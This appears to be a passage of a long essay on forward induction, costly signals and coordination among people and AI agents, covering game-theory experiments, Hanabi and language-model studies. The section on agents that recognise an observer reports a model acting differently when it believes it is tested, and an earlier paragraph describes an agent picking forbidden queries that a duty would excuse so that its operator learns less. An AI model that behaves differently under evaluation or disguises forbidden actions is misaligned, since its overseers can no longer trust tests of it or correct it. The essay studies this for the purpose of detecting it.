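Take the fallback out of the negotiation. Before the agents submit their formats, the buyer's agent can now destroy a credit note worth 1 to its own company, in full view of the supplier's agent. Destroying the note achieves nothing else. The payoffs, with the buyer's first, are:

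| Outcome | Note kept | Note destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Both submit the buyer's format | 3, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Both submit the supplier's format | 1, 3 | 0, 3 |
| Mismatch | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |

The argument runs as follows:

1. A rational buyer's agent never destroys the note and then submits the supplier's format, because that gives it 0 at most. It can always expect more by keeping the note. If it thinks the supplier's agent would then submit the buyer's format with probability p, it expects 3p from submitting the buyer's format and 1 − p from submitting the supplier's, and the larger of these is never below 3/4.
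2. If the supplier's agent sees the note destroyed and still believes that the buyer's agent is rational, it expects the buyer's format and submits the same.
3. A buyer's agent that foresees this can get 2 by destroying the note.
4. It will therefore never keep the note and submit the supplier's format, which gives it 1 at most.
5. If the supplier's agent has followed the reasoning this far and sees the note kept, it again expects the buyer's format and gives way.
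6. A buyer's agent that foresees this as well keeps the note and gets 3.

So the buyer's agent gets its favourite outcome without destroying anything. Keeping the note signals the same plan as destroying it would, but only because the agent could have destroyed it.

With these payoffs, any sacrifice between 1/4 and 2 would work. A smaller one would be compatible with either plan, and a larger one would leave the buyer's agent with less than the 1 it could get by giving way. In some games no single amount works. Ben-Porath and Dekel describe two players who get 90 each from one way of coordinating, 72 each from another and nothing from a mismatch. Player 1 can always expect at least 40 without burning anything, so she must burn at least 32 to show that she is aiming for 90. That would leave her with 58 at most, and she might prefer to burn nothing and settle for 72. The argument works again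 if she can choose how much to burn from many small amounts. Ben-Porath and Dekel prove that she then gets her favourite outcome in any finite two-player game where she has a unique favourite and the other player would do strictly worse by deviating from it.

### How much shared reasoning it takes

*How burning money requires a lot of rationality to be effective* (2012) states the usual objection in its title. On the levels of sophistication introduced earlier, the supplier's agent gives way after a burn if it is at level 1. To give way without a burn, it has to be at level 3, and the buyer's agent can count on this only at level 4. With the fallback, levels 1 and 2 were enough. Ben-Porath and Dekel mention another objection, from the economist Ariel Rubinstein, that people don't regard some costly signals, such as burning money, as relevant to the game.

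Defenders can reply that the argument only applies the same principle several times. Shimoji proves that in these games, extensive-form rationalizability, the procedure behind forward induction, leads to the same unique outcome as Ben-Porath and Dekel's elimination of weakly dominated strategies. Anyone who accepts forward induction at every level must therefore accept the conclusion. But this doesn't make two real agents any more likely to reach level 4, which is a question for experiments.

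The objection is much weaker against diagnosis. An observer who actually sees money burned needs only level 1 to interpret it. An agent even has a good reason to burn money if the other side reasons less deeply. Suppose the buyer's agent is sure that the supplier's agent would understand a burn, but thinks it would give way without one only with probability r. Keeping the note and submitting its own format is worth 3r, and destroying it is worth 2, so the buyer's agent should destroy the note whenever r is below two thirds.

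Ben-Porath and Dekel themselves also note that the other player may be able to answer. If both players can burn money in turn, the one who burns last has the advantage. The same problem arises when a player refuses a fallback. Suppose the supplier's agent, after seeing the refusal, can destroy 1 unit of its own. It would do so only if it meant to submit its own format, so the buyer's agent would have to give way and accept 1. Foreseeing this, the buyer's agent takes the fallback, which is worth 2. Signals about a player's type don't have this weakness, because the receiver can't change the sender's abilities or goals by sending a signal back.

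What burning money signals also depends on whether the sender can commit to a rule in advance. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) considers a defender who may have high or low resolve. Without commitment, a highly resolved defender burns just enough money to make imitation unattractive. But if the defender can commit to a rule before learning its own resolve, the cheapest way to separate the two types is for one to do nothing and the other to take the least costly action, and burning money then reveals low resolve. An observer therefore has to know which rule produced the burn to interpret it.

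### Imitating a committed player

In the negotiation, a buyer's agent gains little by signaling a false plan. Once the supplier's agent submits the buyer's format, the buyer's agent does best to submit it too, so the signal comes true. Signals about what kind of player someone is can be more misleading.

The standard example is Selten's chain-store game. A firm has branches in 20 towns, and in each town in turn a different competitor decides whether to enter the market. If the competitor stays out, he gets 1 and the firm gets 5. If he enters, the firm can share the market, which gives both 2, or start a price war, which gives both 0. The firm has no reason to fight in the last town, so nothing it did earlier can deter the last competitor. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier town, so the firm should always share.

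In 1982, Kreps and Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that this changes if the competitors think there is a small chance that the firm is committed to fighting every entrant. A rational firm then gains by behaving like a committed one. With the payoffs above, Kreps and Wilson's solution implies that the first 17 competitors stay out if the chance of commitment is 10%, and that the first 14 still do if it is 1%.

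An example with two towns shows how the imitation works. Suppose the chance of commitment is 10%, the first competitor enters, and the firm fights. If the second competitor assumes that only a committed firm would fight, he stays out. A rational firm would then earn 0 + 5 by fighting and only 2 + 2 by sharing, so it would always fight, and the second competitor could learn nothing from the price war. The chance that the firm would share with him would still be 90%, so he would have earned 1.8 on average by entering, compared with 1 by staying out.

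A competitor who allows for imitation draws a weaker conclusion from a price war. In equilibrium, a rational firm fights in the first town one time in nine, so a fight raises the probability that the firm is committed from 10% to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9), or 50%. It would rise to 100% if rational firms had no reason to imitate committed ones. At 50%, entering and staying out are worth the same to the competitor.

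An observer who finds a purpose in everything is like the naive competitor. Suppose the operator in the earlier database example excuses a forbidden query whenever one of the agent's duties would explain it. An agent with a different goal then only has to pick queries that some duty would explain. In Bayes' rule, the possibility of imitation raises the probability of the query under the other goal, so the operator learns less from seeing it. She can learn more from actions that an imitator would lose too much by taking, as the seller in the earlier example would by offering a warranty on a faulty machine.

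### Hanabi and private conventions

Partners with the same goal have no reason to deceive each other, but they can still misunderstand each other. Researchers study this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The team tries to build five piles, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. On their turn, players can play a card, discard one, or use a token to point out all the cards of one colour or number in a partner's hand. If a player plays a card that doesn't fit, the team loses one of its three lives.

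Experienced players treat an odd hint as meaningful. Suppose the red pile stands at 1 and Ann points out a red 3 that nobody can play yet. The hint makes sense if Bob has the red 2, so he plays an unknown card from a position they agreed on in advance. Players call this a finesse. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) reports 193 cases in public game records in which someone played a card that no hint had pointed out, immediately after a colour hint about a different card. The expected failure rate for these plays, based only on the literal content of the hints and the visible cards, was 69.6%, but the actual rate was 5.7%.

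Bob's inference has the form of forward induction, but he doesn't have to work it out from scratch, because the players in these records belong to a community that publishes and teaches its conventions. Ann can count on Bob to understand her because they have both learned the same system.

People also seem to look for a purpose where there isn't one. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, analysed games people had played with three AI partners. Two of the programs chose hints to prompt particular actions, while the third, Outer, gave informative hints with no such intention. The cards people chose to play had a similar literal probability of failing with all three partners (38% to 41%), but the actual failure rate was 14.4% with one of the intention-based programs and 34.4% with Outer. Two participants made more than half of the plays, though the failure rate was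 also higher with Outer in comparisons within participants.

AI agents can have the opposite problem and rely on conventions that nobody else knows. In self-play, agents learn by practising only with each other. One pair may come to use "green" to mean "play your oldest card", and another pair may learn something different. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a small game. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. A correct guess earns the team 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game and earn 1 point. Bob can decline to guess, which earns 0.5. Agents trained in self-play all learned to use the light, but for some it meant "cat" and for others "dog". When Hu and colleagues paired agents from different training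 runs, they scored 10 about half the time and −10 otherwise.

Off-belief learning prevents this by changing how agents interpret the past. An agent learns a new policy π₁ while treating everything that has already happened as the work of a fixed policy π₀, which at first chooses at random. For a history h, it calculates

V(h) = Σ B₀(w | h) × V₁(w)

In this formula, w is a possible hidden situation, B₀(w | h) is its probability if π₀ had made all the past moves, and V₁(w) is the expected score if everyone follows π₁ from now on. In the pet game, an Alice who moved at random would be as likely to switch on the light for a cat as for a dog, so Bob learns nothing from the light. His expected score from guessing is 0, so he takes 0.5 instead. Removing the wall gives the team 10 − 5 = 5, so Alice removes it. Separately trained agents all reach this solution.

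The first level of off-belief learning is close to Perea's belief in future rationality, since the agent expects sensible moves from now on and looks for no purpose in earlier ones. Higher levels bring interpretation back gradually. A level-2 agent interprets past moves as those of a level-1 agent, and so on. Hu and colleagues reported these average Hanabi scores for two players:

| Agents | With their training partners | With separately trained partners | With a bot that imitates people |
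|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The self-play agents had a different network design, so the comparison isn't exact, but a drop from about 24 points to 2.5 is far too large for the difference in design to explain.

This safety has a drawback. Fukushima and Puphal found that when people played a card just after a colour hint about a different card, their failure rate was 61 percentage points lower than a literal reading of the hints would predict. For level-5 agents the difference was 14 points, and they rarely made such plays. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that agents can't learn a finesse if they interpret every hint as coming from a fixed earlier policy.

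### Language models as partners

Language models learn from human text, so they bring many shared conventions to a game without having practised together. They also seem better at interpreting others than at predicting how others will interpret them. *LLM-HANABI* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) had 14 models play Hanabi. For each hint, the player giving it wrote down the reason for it and how the partner would interpret it, and the partner wrote down what it seemed to mean. Another model scored how well these statements matched. Every model scored higher for interpreting than for predicting; DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 87 out of 100 for interpreting and 68 for predicting. Scores for interpreting also correlated more closely with success in the game (0.76 against 0.58). If this holds more generally, the fifth premise is harder to satisfy than an agent's skill at diagnosis would suggest.

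The pet game shows that two players can both treat a move as a signal but give it opposite meanings. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) gave the game to pairs of language models in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*. As Alice, Gemini 3 Pro wrote in its reasoning that neither meaning of the light was better, but used the light anyway, with "on" for a cat. As Bob, GPT-5.2 took "on" for a dog to be the "natural convention".

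The models did worse when told that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75% of the time to about 5%, and otherwise always switched on the light, whichever pet it saw. It acted as if a copy would know what it meant, although its signal no longer carried any information. A short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions led the models to remove the wall consistently, but in games where partners could have built a convention as they played, it made them too cautious to try.

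Greater capability doesn't reliably solve the problem when a model picks moves from a description of the game. Hayler and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2, while Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed it more often when they reasoned for longer.

Models do much better when they can experiment first. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave recent models two hours to write a program meant to play a game well with unknown partners, test it against copies of itself and improve it. In a version of the cooking game Overcooked and in the card game Yokai, the programs outscored all earlier methods when paired with programs from separate runs.

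Chirra and colleagues also paired the Hanabi programs with a bot that follows the published human conventions. Level-4 off-belief agents scored 5.19 with it on average, and a program by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 14.87. When the model had a written description of the conventions, its program scored 20.25, close to the 21.05 the bot scored with a copy of itself. Programs written from the description could also carry out a finesse. So an AI agent can learn to make and interpret odd moves, but it is much more reliable when someone tells it which conventions its partner uses.

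Where there is no agreed system, models may still coordinate on whatever stands out. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models and found that they often did this as well as people or better. They failed when what stood out depended on cultural knowledge or a common-sense feel for numbers. An observer also can't assume that agents that work well together have developed a private code. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) studied reference games, in which one partner describes something so that the other can identify it. Human pairs gradually shortened their descriptions and settled on their own terms. Pairs of models succeeded without doing so, and their wording overlapped just as much when they had no shared history.

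### Agents that recognise an observer

An AI agent can take an observer into account only if it has reason to think there is one. Sometimes its instructions mention a reviewer, or it is negotiating with another party that will obviously respond. It may also infer an observer from the situation, since training on scored attempts rewards models for learning what a scorer expects, and a contrived task can look like a test.

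There is good evidence that models recognise some tests. The essay *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* discusses a finding by Google DeepMind's interpretability team that Gemini 3.1 Pro often identifies a test scenario as artificial. It tends to avoid the bait if it takes the scenario to be a trap, but if it takes it to be a puzzle or a simulation, it may conclude that the experimenter expects the unethical option, and choose it. It behaved unethically in about a quarter of the cases in which it thought it was being evaluated.

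A surprising action in a test is harder to interpret when the model expects someone to interpret it. The model may be doing what it thinks the experimenter wants, in which case the action reveals little about what it would do for its own reasons or in real use. The model may also be wrong about the observer, as when an agent writes for a scorer it has only imagined.

An agent may recognise that it is being tested without changing its behaviour to send a signal. An observer can check whether the audience matters by comparing what the agent does in otherwise identical situations with and without signs of being watched. If the surprising action appears only when those signs are present, the agent is probably responding to what it thinks the observer expects. If the action appears equally often without them, the observer can ask what else would make it worthwhile.

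## Whether people and language models reason this way

A signal is useless if the other player interprets it differently than the sender intended, and theory alone cannot determine how real players will interpret it. Since around 1990, economists have paid students to play the games that theorists argue about. These experiments are hard to interpret because a player who gives something up also moves first and draws attention to herself, and either of these could persuade the other player to give way.

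### Giving up a fallback

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1993), in *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games*, tested the game on which the negotiation example is based. One player chose between a certain payoff and playing a Battle of the Sexes. The offer of a certain payoff changed how people played, but the results gave only limited support for forward induction. Part of the effect seemed to come from a focal point, an outcome that people choose because it stands out. Giving only one player an alternative sets her apart, which may be enough to make both players think of her favourite outcome.

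One way to separate the two explanations is to make the fallback nearly worthless. If the buyer's agent refuses a fallback worth less than 1, the refusal doesn't show which format it plans to submit, so a supplier's agent that gave way after such a refusal could not be using forward induction.

In *Loss Avoidance and Forward Induction in Experimental Coordination Games*, Cachon and Camerer (1996) studied players who all preferred the same equilibrium but tended to settle on a worse one. Suppose the worse equilibrium pays 4, the better one pays 10, and taking part costs 6. Anyone who chooses to pay must be hoping for the better equilibrium, because the worse one would leave her with a loss of 2. Cachon and Camerer made the payment compulsory, so players couldn't infer anything about each other's hopes from it.

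Coordination improved even when the fee was compulsory. Cachon and Camerer concluded that people expect others to avoid strategies that always lose money, whether or not they chose to pay. This explanation held when payoffs depended on the group's median effort, but when they depended on the lowest effort, players did better only if the fee was optional.

Players may also understand forward induction without acting on it. Evdokimov and Rustichini (2016), in *Forward induction*, asked people to write detailed reports of their thinking during a Battle of the Sexes with an outside option. Many reports showed an excellent understanding of the argument, and the people who wrote them were more likely to behave as it predicts than people who wrote about the advantage of moving first. Some first movers held back because they doubted that the other player would understand the signal.

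A market experiment also gave mixed results. Brandts, Cabrales and Charness (2007) studied firms that invest in capacity to keep competitors out. The established firms kept the market, contrary to what forward induction predicts, but this kind of reasoning did seem to affect most participants.

### Burning money in the laboratory

In 2005, Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller reported that players who could burn money did so only about 6% of the time. First movers gained nothing from having the option when the game was shown as a table of payoffs. They did gain when it was shown as a tree of successive moves, but a choice between two identical games, which could not signal anything, helped them in much the same way.

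A later experiment in Wrocław, with 96 students, made the game easier to follow. The first mover began by picking one of two versions of the game. Each player then chose a large or a small set of figures, which were worth money. If they chose different sets, one got seven figures and the other five. If they chose the same set, the first mover got four and the second mover got three or one. In one variant, the first mover lost one figure in one version and two in the other, whatever happened.

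She could be sure of three figures in the cheaper version. In the more expensive version, she could end up with more than three only by getting the large set to herself, which would leave her with five. By picking the expensive version, she therefore signalled that she would go for the large set.

First movers burned the extra figure in 37.5% of rounds. They got their favourite outcome in 38% of the rounds in which they burned it and 12% of the rounds in which they didn't. In a control group, first movers pressed one of two keys without knowing which would burn the figure. They still moved first, but any burn was accidental and had much less effect on what either player did next.

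To interpret a sacrifice, an observer has to check what the other player could have had. The experimenters also tracked the eyes of one student in each session. In 62.5% of tracked rounds, second movers looked at the version that the first mover had rejected, compared with 14% in the control group. When they looked, burning raised the frequency of the first mover's favourite outcome from 4% to 69%, though these figures come from only a few players.

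There was much less support for the theory's further claim that a player gains from being able to burn money even if she doesn't. First movers who kept their money got their least favourite outcome in 50% of rounds, compared with 41% in earlier rounds with no option to burn. Perhaps second movers took the decision not to burn as a sign that the first mover would settle for less. That inference is natural if burning signals ambition, but the full argument requires second movers to infer the opposite.

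### When one outcome looks fair

Forward induction did worst in a game with an obviously fair outcome. Balkenborg and Nagel (2015), in *An Experiment on Forward versus Backward Induction*, report 13 sessions in Bonn in 1989 and 1990, in which 154 students played 50 rounds against changing partners. In about half the plays, player 1 could take a fallback that paid 7 to her and 4 to player 2. If she declined, both players chose between a 9–3 split in her favour and a 6–6 split, and both got nothing if their choices differed. In the other plays, they chose a split without the fallback being offered.

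A player 1 who cares only about her own payoff would never give up the fallback of 7 for the 6 she gets from an equal split. If she refuses the fallback, player 2 should infer that she wants 9 and agree to it, since 3 is better than nothing. In play, player 1 took the fallback 88% of the time, and fewer than 2% of plays ended in the 9–3 split. When there was no fallback, 86% of plays ended in the equal split.

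The refusals still had some effect:

| Behaviour in the choice of split | After player 1 declined the fallback | When there was no fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chose 9–3 | 57% | 11% |
| Player 2 chose 9–3 | 18% | 4% |
| Mismatch | 49% | 14% |

Both players moved in the direction that forward induction predicts, but player 2 didn't move far enough to make declining the fallback worthwhile. With an 18% chance of agreement, player 1 could expect about 1.6 from holding out for 9, far less than the 7 she would get from the fallback. She would have needed at least a 78% chance of agreement to do as well by holding out.

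Player 2's resistance made sense too. Agreeing to 9–3 pays him more on average only if player 1 asks for it more than two-thirds of the time, and she asked for it 57% of the time. At that rate, he could expect 1.7 from agreeing and 2.6 from choosing the equal split, so he would have earned less on average by treating her refusal as proof that she would ask for 9–3.

Of the players who declined the fallback, 43% went on to choose the equal split. Some may have made a mistake, but others may have preferred 6 each to 7–4 because it was fairer. For them, declining and then splitting equally would have been rational. Forward induction depends on how players value the outcomes, and the payoffs on the screen were only amounts of money.

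Fairness matters to player 2 as well. In experiments where one person proposes a division and the other can reject it, some people choose nothing over an unequal share. If just over two-ninths of player 2s did the same, player 1 would do worse on average by holding out for 9, even if everyone else agreed to it. Balkenborg and Nagel cite an estimate that between 40% and 70% would reject 9–3. They suspect fairness explains why their results differ from those of experiments with a symmetrical Battle of the Sexes, where neither outcome is fairer and forward induction has sometimes predicted behavior well.

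Experience could have changed this. In sessions where more first movers had declined and held out for 9, more second movers later chose 9–3. But too few second movers ever did so to make holding out profitable, so first movers had little reason to keep trying it.

### A computer that gave up a sure prize

In the experiments described so far, both players chose a format or a split at the same time. *Do players reason by forward induction in dynamic perfect information games?* (Ghosh, Heifetz and Verbrugge, 2016) used games in which players took turns and saw every earlier move. Fifty students at the University of Groningen, with little or no knowledge of game theory, played against a computer. A marble rolled through a series of trapdoors, some controlled by the student and some by the computer, and landed in a bin that held a prize for each player.

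The students knew that the computer did not learn from earlier games and that it always made the best reply to some plan it attributed to them. Its moves could therefore reflect a strange belief about the student but never a slip. After 14 practice games, each student played six different games eight times, with the trapdoors rearranged so that the repetitions were hard to recognise.

Two of the games differed only in the order of two of the computer's prizes. The first was Reny's game, described earlier, with the computer as player 1. The computer could take 3 by stopping immediately, but it often continued, and the student then had to stop or continue. If she continued, the computer could take 2 or gamble that she would make a mistake at her last move, which would give it 4.

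As before, by forward induction, the student should continue in this game, because the computer must be aiming for 4. In the second game, the computer turned down 2 and could then stop for 3, so the student should stop first, as in the Centipede. A third game was the same as Reny's game but started at the student's first move, so the computer had not turned anything down.

| Game | Prize the computer turned down | Prize if it stops at its next move | What the student should do under forward induction |
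|---|---|---|---|
| Reny's game | 3 | 2 | Continue |
| Prizes swapped | 2 | 3 | Stop |
| Reny's game without the first move | None | 2 | Stop |

The comparison between the first two games seemed to support forward induction, since 42 of the 50 students continued at least as often in Reny's game as in the version with swapped prizes. But the third game was evidence against it. If students continued in Reny's game because the computer had given up 3, they should have continued less often in the third game, where it had given up nothing. Only two students showed this pattern clearly and four more showed it slightly, while 24 continued more often in the third game.

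Most students seem to have looked only at what the computer could still win. They expected it to gamble on 4 when its next safe prize was 2, but to take the safe prize when it was 3. This reasoning leads to the same choices as forward induction in the first two games, but it ignores what happened earlier in the game.

Two further games make the coincidence easy to see. In both, the student's last two options were worth the same to her but gave the computer either 4 or 1, so the computer could not predict which she would pick. As before, the computer had already turned down one prize and could still take another. It had turned down 3 and could take 2 in the first game, and these amounts were swapped in the second. One student explained that the computer would take the option with the highest expected value, and calculated that the gamble was worth 2.5. This student would therefore expect the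 computer to gamble in the first game, where the safe prize was 2, and to take the safe prize of 3 in the second. Forward induction also recommends that the student continue in the first game, and it allows either move in the second. Of the 50 students, 47 continued at least as often in the first game as in the second.

Other students wrote about safe and dangerous options. Ghosh and colleagues therefore concluded that the results were not conclusive evidence of forward induction, because they could reflect how much risk the students expected the computer to take. Only one student whose choices fitted the theory also described something like it. This student noticed that the computer sometimes didn't expect people to play sensibly, and took more risks when that happened.

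The design may also have made forward induction harder to detect. Each marble was worth 4 cents, so a wrong guess cost little. Because the computer turned down its first prize so often, the students probably stopped finding it surprising. Any laboratory study of off-path actions has this problem, since an experimenter needs many examples of an event that players are supposed to think won't happen.

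In 2017, the same team, joined by Harmen de Weerd, published a second experiment with 50 participants and new prizes, chosen to make expected-value calculations less likely to interfere. The participants as a group still slightly favoured the forward-induction choice. But they mostly explained their strategies in terms of their own attitude to risk and the attitude they attributed to the computer.

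### What players believe after a surprise

Choices alone can't show whether an observer kept believing that the other player was rational, because different beliefs can lead to the same choice. Wang (2015), in *Belief and Higher-Order Belief in the Centipede Games*, asked players about their beliefs directly. The experiment had 120 students at the University of Pittsburgh, who played a three-move Centipede for 15 rounds. In the main version, the payoffs were:

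| Game ends at | Player A | Player B |
|---|---|---|
| Move 1, A stops | 20 | 10 |
| Move 2, B stops | 10 | 40 |
| Move 3, A stops | 40 | 30 |
| Nobody stops | 25 | 45 |

Player A chose a plan and predicted whether Player B would continue. B then gave a probability for each combination of A's plan and prediction, and gave new probabilities if A continued at the first move. Wang could therefore compare B's beliefs before and after A made a move that backward induction rules out.

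A's decision to continue is rational only if A expects B to continue as well and plans to stop at move 3 and take 40. An observer who strongly believes in A's rationality should become certain that A has this expectation and this plan. Players in B's position seldom did. The test is strict, since a player who was 95% sure would fail it, but it follows from the definition of strong belief.

Players were more consistent in their own choices. Wang found that the share who made the best choice given their stated beliefs was below 100% but not significantly below 80%. Most players were therefore roughly rational, but they did not assume that someone who had surprised them was rational too.

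In a second version, the two payoffs always added up to 50, so continuing could no longer make both players better off. Players then acted on their beliefs more often, but B was, if anything, less likely to explain A's surprising move as rational. Wang explains this by suggesting that some people care about the total payoff. B can imagine that A continued to benefit both players in the main version, but not when the total is fixed.

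People may also choose between forward and backward induction according to how they explain a surprising move. In *How do people reason in dynamic games?*, Chlaß and Perea (2016) had people play against a computer that usually chose rationally but occasionally moved at random, with a small probability that everyone knew. Which kind of reasoning participants used depended partly on whether they thought the computer's earlier move was a choice or a mistake, and partly on their personality. People therefore seem to use forward induction when they have already decided that a move was deliberate.

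Most experiments use only one game, so it is still hard to tell how far a person's reasoning carries over from one game to another. In *Approximate Common Beliefs in Rationality in Dynamic Games*, Garcia-Galocha, Kovarik and Zuazo-Garin (2026) registered a plan in June 2026 to have each participant play a Centipede, a Battle of the Sexes with an outside option and a modified version of Reny's game.

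### What people expect of AI opponents

If people interpret a surprising move according to how rational they think the other player is, then how rational they think AI systems are will affect how they interpret an AI's moves. An older experiment by Trey Hedden and Jun Zhang, which Ghosh and colleagues cite, suggested that people's beliefs about whether they are playing a person or a computer might make little difference. All the participants played against a computer, but the experimenters told some of them that they were playing against a person, and the two groups made similar decisions.

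People may reason differently about language models, because they have opinions about how well the models reason. In 2025, Darija Barak and Miguel Costa-Gomes reported an experiment in which people played a guessing game against other people and against language models. Each player names a number, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average. If all players reason without limit, they all name zero. Participants named lower numbers against language models than against people, mainly because more of them chose zero. Those who did said they chose it because the models reason well and, unexpectedly, because the models tend to cooperate.

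The shift came mainly from participants who were good at strategic reasoning. They may be the most inclined to look for a purpose in an AI agent's unexpected move, and the most likely to infer one when the move was just a mistake. The guessing game can't confirm this because everyone chooses at the same time, so nobody sees an unexpected move to interpret.

### How to test a language model as the observer

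A language model observing another player has to infer something from that player's move and then act on the inference. The Hanabi and repeated-game experiments described earlier test parts of this, but they don't isolate what the model infers from a payoff the player gave up.

The pet game comes closer. If Alice switches on the light instead of removing the wall, and expects Bob to guess, she must think he is at least 75% likely to guess correctly. Bob can therefore infer that she expects him to understand the light, but not whether it means a cat or a dog. GPT-5.2 read the light the wrong way, but this was not necessarily a failure of forward induction, which doesn't determine which animal the light means.

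A direct test could put a model in the place of the supplier's agent in the negotiation. It would see the payoffs and the record of earlier deals, all of which ended with the supplier's format. It would first forecast what the buyer's agent will do, to confirm that a refusal would come as a surprise. Then the experimenter would vary the refusal:

| What happens | Best explanation if the buyer's agent is rational | Format the model should submit |
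|---|---|---|
| The buyer's agent declines a fallback worth 2 | It expects its own format to win | Buyer's |
| The buyer's agent declines a fallback worth 0.5 | It may still expect the supplier's format to win | Supplier's |
| A coin toss removes a fallback worth 2 | The buyer's agent made no choice | Supplier's |
| The buyer's agent declines a fallback worth 3.5 | None | Either |

A model that submitted the buyer's format in the first two cases would be treating any refusal as a sign of confidence. One that submitted it in the first and third might simply favour whichever side had the extra option, as Cooper and colleagues suspected their participants did. A model would be using what the buyer's agent chose to give up only if its answer in the first case differed from its answer in the next two.

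An experiment could also raise the value of the fallback in small steps from 0.5 to 2.5. Strict forward induction predicts that the observer will change format suddenly as the value passes 1. An observer who allows for mistakes, and expects mistakes that lose more to be rarer, should change format more gradually.

As in Chlaß and Perea's experiment, the model could also learn how often refusals happen by accident. Suppose the buyer's agent deliberately declines in one deal in 100 because it expects its own format to win, and a fault sends a refusal equally often. After a refusal, the chance that the buyer's agent will submit its own format is 50%. Giving way is the better reply only if that chance is above 75%, so the model should insist on the supplier's format. If faults occur in only one deal in 1,000, the chance is about 91% and the model should give way. A model that gave way in both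 cases would be treating the refusal as stronger evidence of the buyer's agent's plan than it is when faults are common.

The experimenter should collect forecasts and moves in separate runs, because asking for a forecast may prompt reasoning that the model would not otherwise do. If the model forecasts a 90% chance of the buyer's format but submits the supplier's, it has made the inference and failed to use it. If it forecasts a 50% chance and submits the supplier's format, its move is sensible and any problem lies in the inference. Both forecasts and moves should be checked because people in Wang's results didn't always act on their stated beliefs.

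The Battle of the Sexes with an outside option is a textbook example, so a model may recognise it and recite the solution. Changing the story and payoffs would make this less likely, as would giving the fallback to the other party in half the runs. A harder version of the test could replace the fallback with the credit note from the burning-money example. A model that gives way when the buyer's agent destroys the note, but not when the agent keeps it, would be reasoning roughly as far as the students in Wrocław did.

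A model that fails may be planning poorly rather than misinterpreting the other player. A game in which the best move doesn't depend on beliefs about the other player can help distinguish these causes. In Avoid 9, two players take turns removing one, two or three items from a box of nine, and whoever takes the last item loses. The second player can always win by removing four minus the number the first player just took. A model that finds this strategy when the game is described in unfamiliar wording, but ignores the refused fallback, can plan several moves ahead and still miss what another player's choice reveals.

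## Whether a learned policy has stable goals to infer

A language model could pass every test in the previous section and still draw the wrong conclusion when another agent refuses a fallback, because the inference depends on what that agent is like. Two premises of forward induction are especially doubtful when an agent's behaviour comes from training: that it has goals that persist through the episode, and that it pursues them competently in the situation at hand. A textbook player satisfies both by definition, but whether a learned policy does is an empirical question.

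### What it means for a policy to have a goal

On the most permissive account, a system has a goal if assuming it has one helps an observer predict what it does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance. For example, people predict a chess program's moves by assuming it wants to win, because that is easier than tracing its code. On this account, if the predictions are accurate, nothing more is needed for the program to really want to win.

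In 2024 Matt MacDermott and colleagues turned this idea into a measure. They call a decision goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that one can predict the decision by assuming it optimises that function. In their example, a mouse in a maze is most goal-directed towards cheese when it always takes the best step towards the cheese, and least when it wanders at random.

On a stricter account, a goal is a state inside the system that causes its behaviour. Researchers look for such states with probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect a property from a network's internals.

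Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that neither approach measures anything objective. The mouse may want a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and it would take the same path in each case. If the maze contains no cheese, every path serves the goal equally well, so wandering counts as optimal. Adding a second mouse makes the first one's goal harder to infer. If the second mouse sees the first walk away from the cheese, it has to decide whether the first was bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and that depends on what the first mouse expects the second to do. The calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

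Looking inside the system doesn't settle the matter either, because different mechanisms can produce the same cheese-seeking behavior. A mouse that reliably finds cheese may only be tracking something yellow. Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. A classifier given the networks' weights did no better than chance at identifying which task a network had learned. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well a formal model fits a system rather than a property of the system itself.

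The best reply is that measuring goals is useful in practice even if goals may be elusive in theory. They consider this reply themselves and accept it as long as researchers state their modelling assumptions. I think it is enough for forward induction. The buyer's agent may want its own format to win, or to please its company, or to get a high score from an imagined grader. The supplier's agent doesn't have to choose between these descriptions if they all predict that a refusal will be followed by the buyer's format. The difference matters only when the descriptions predict different next moves, and those predictions can be tested. Whether refusals predict formats is also a matter of fact, even though the observer chose the description.

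The classifier experiment is weaker than the rest of their case, because two networks can compute much the same function with very different weights. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found in *Utility Engineering* that probes of a network's activity while it processes a text did better.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

If goals are worth attributing because they predict behaviour, they seem a poor fit for an agent that acts differently each time it starts from the same point. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI models fail inconsistently like this, to learn whether more capable systems will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal.

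They ran each model many times on the same question and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average or typical answer is from the right one. Variance is how much individual answers scatter around that typical answer. Error-incoherence is the variance summed over all questions, divided by the error summed over all questions. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time and 1 if all of its error comes from variance.

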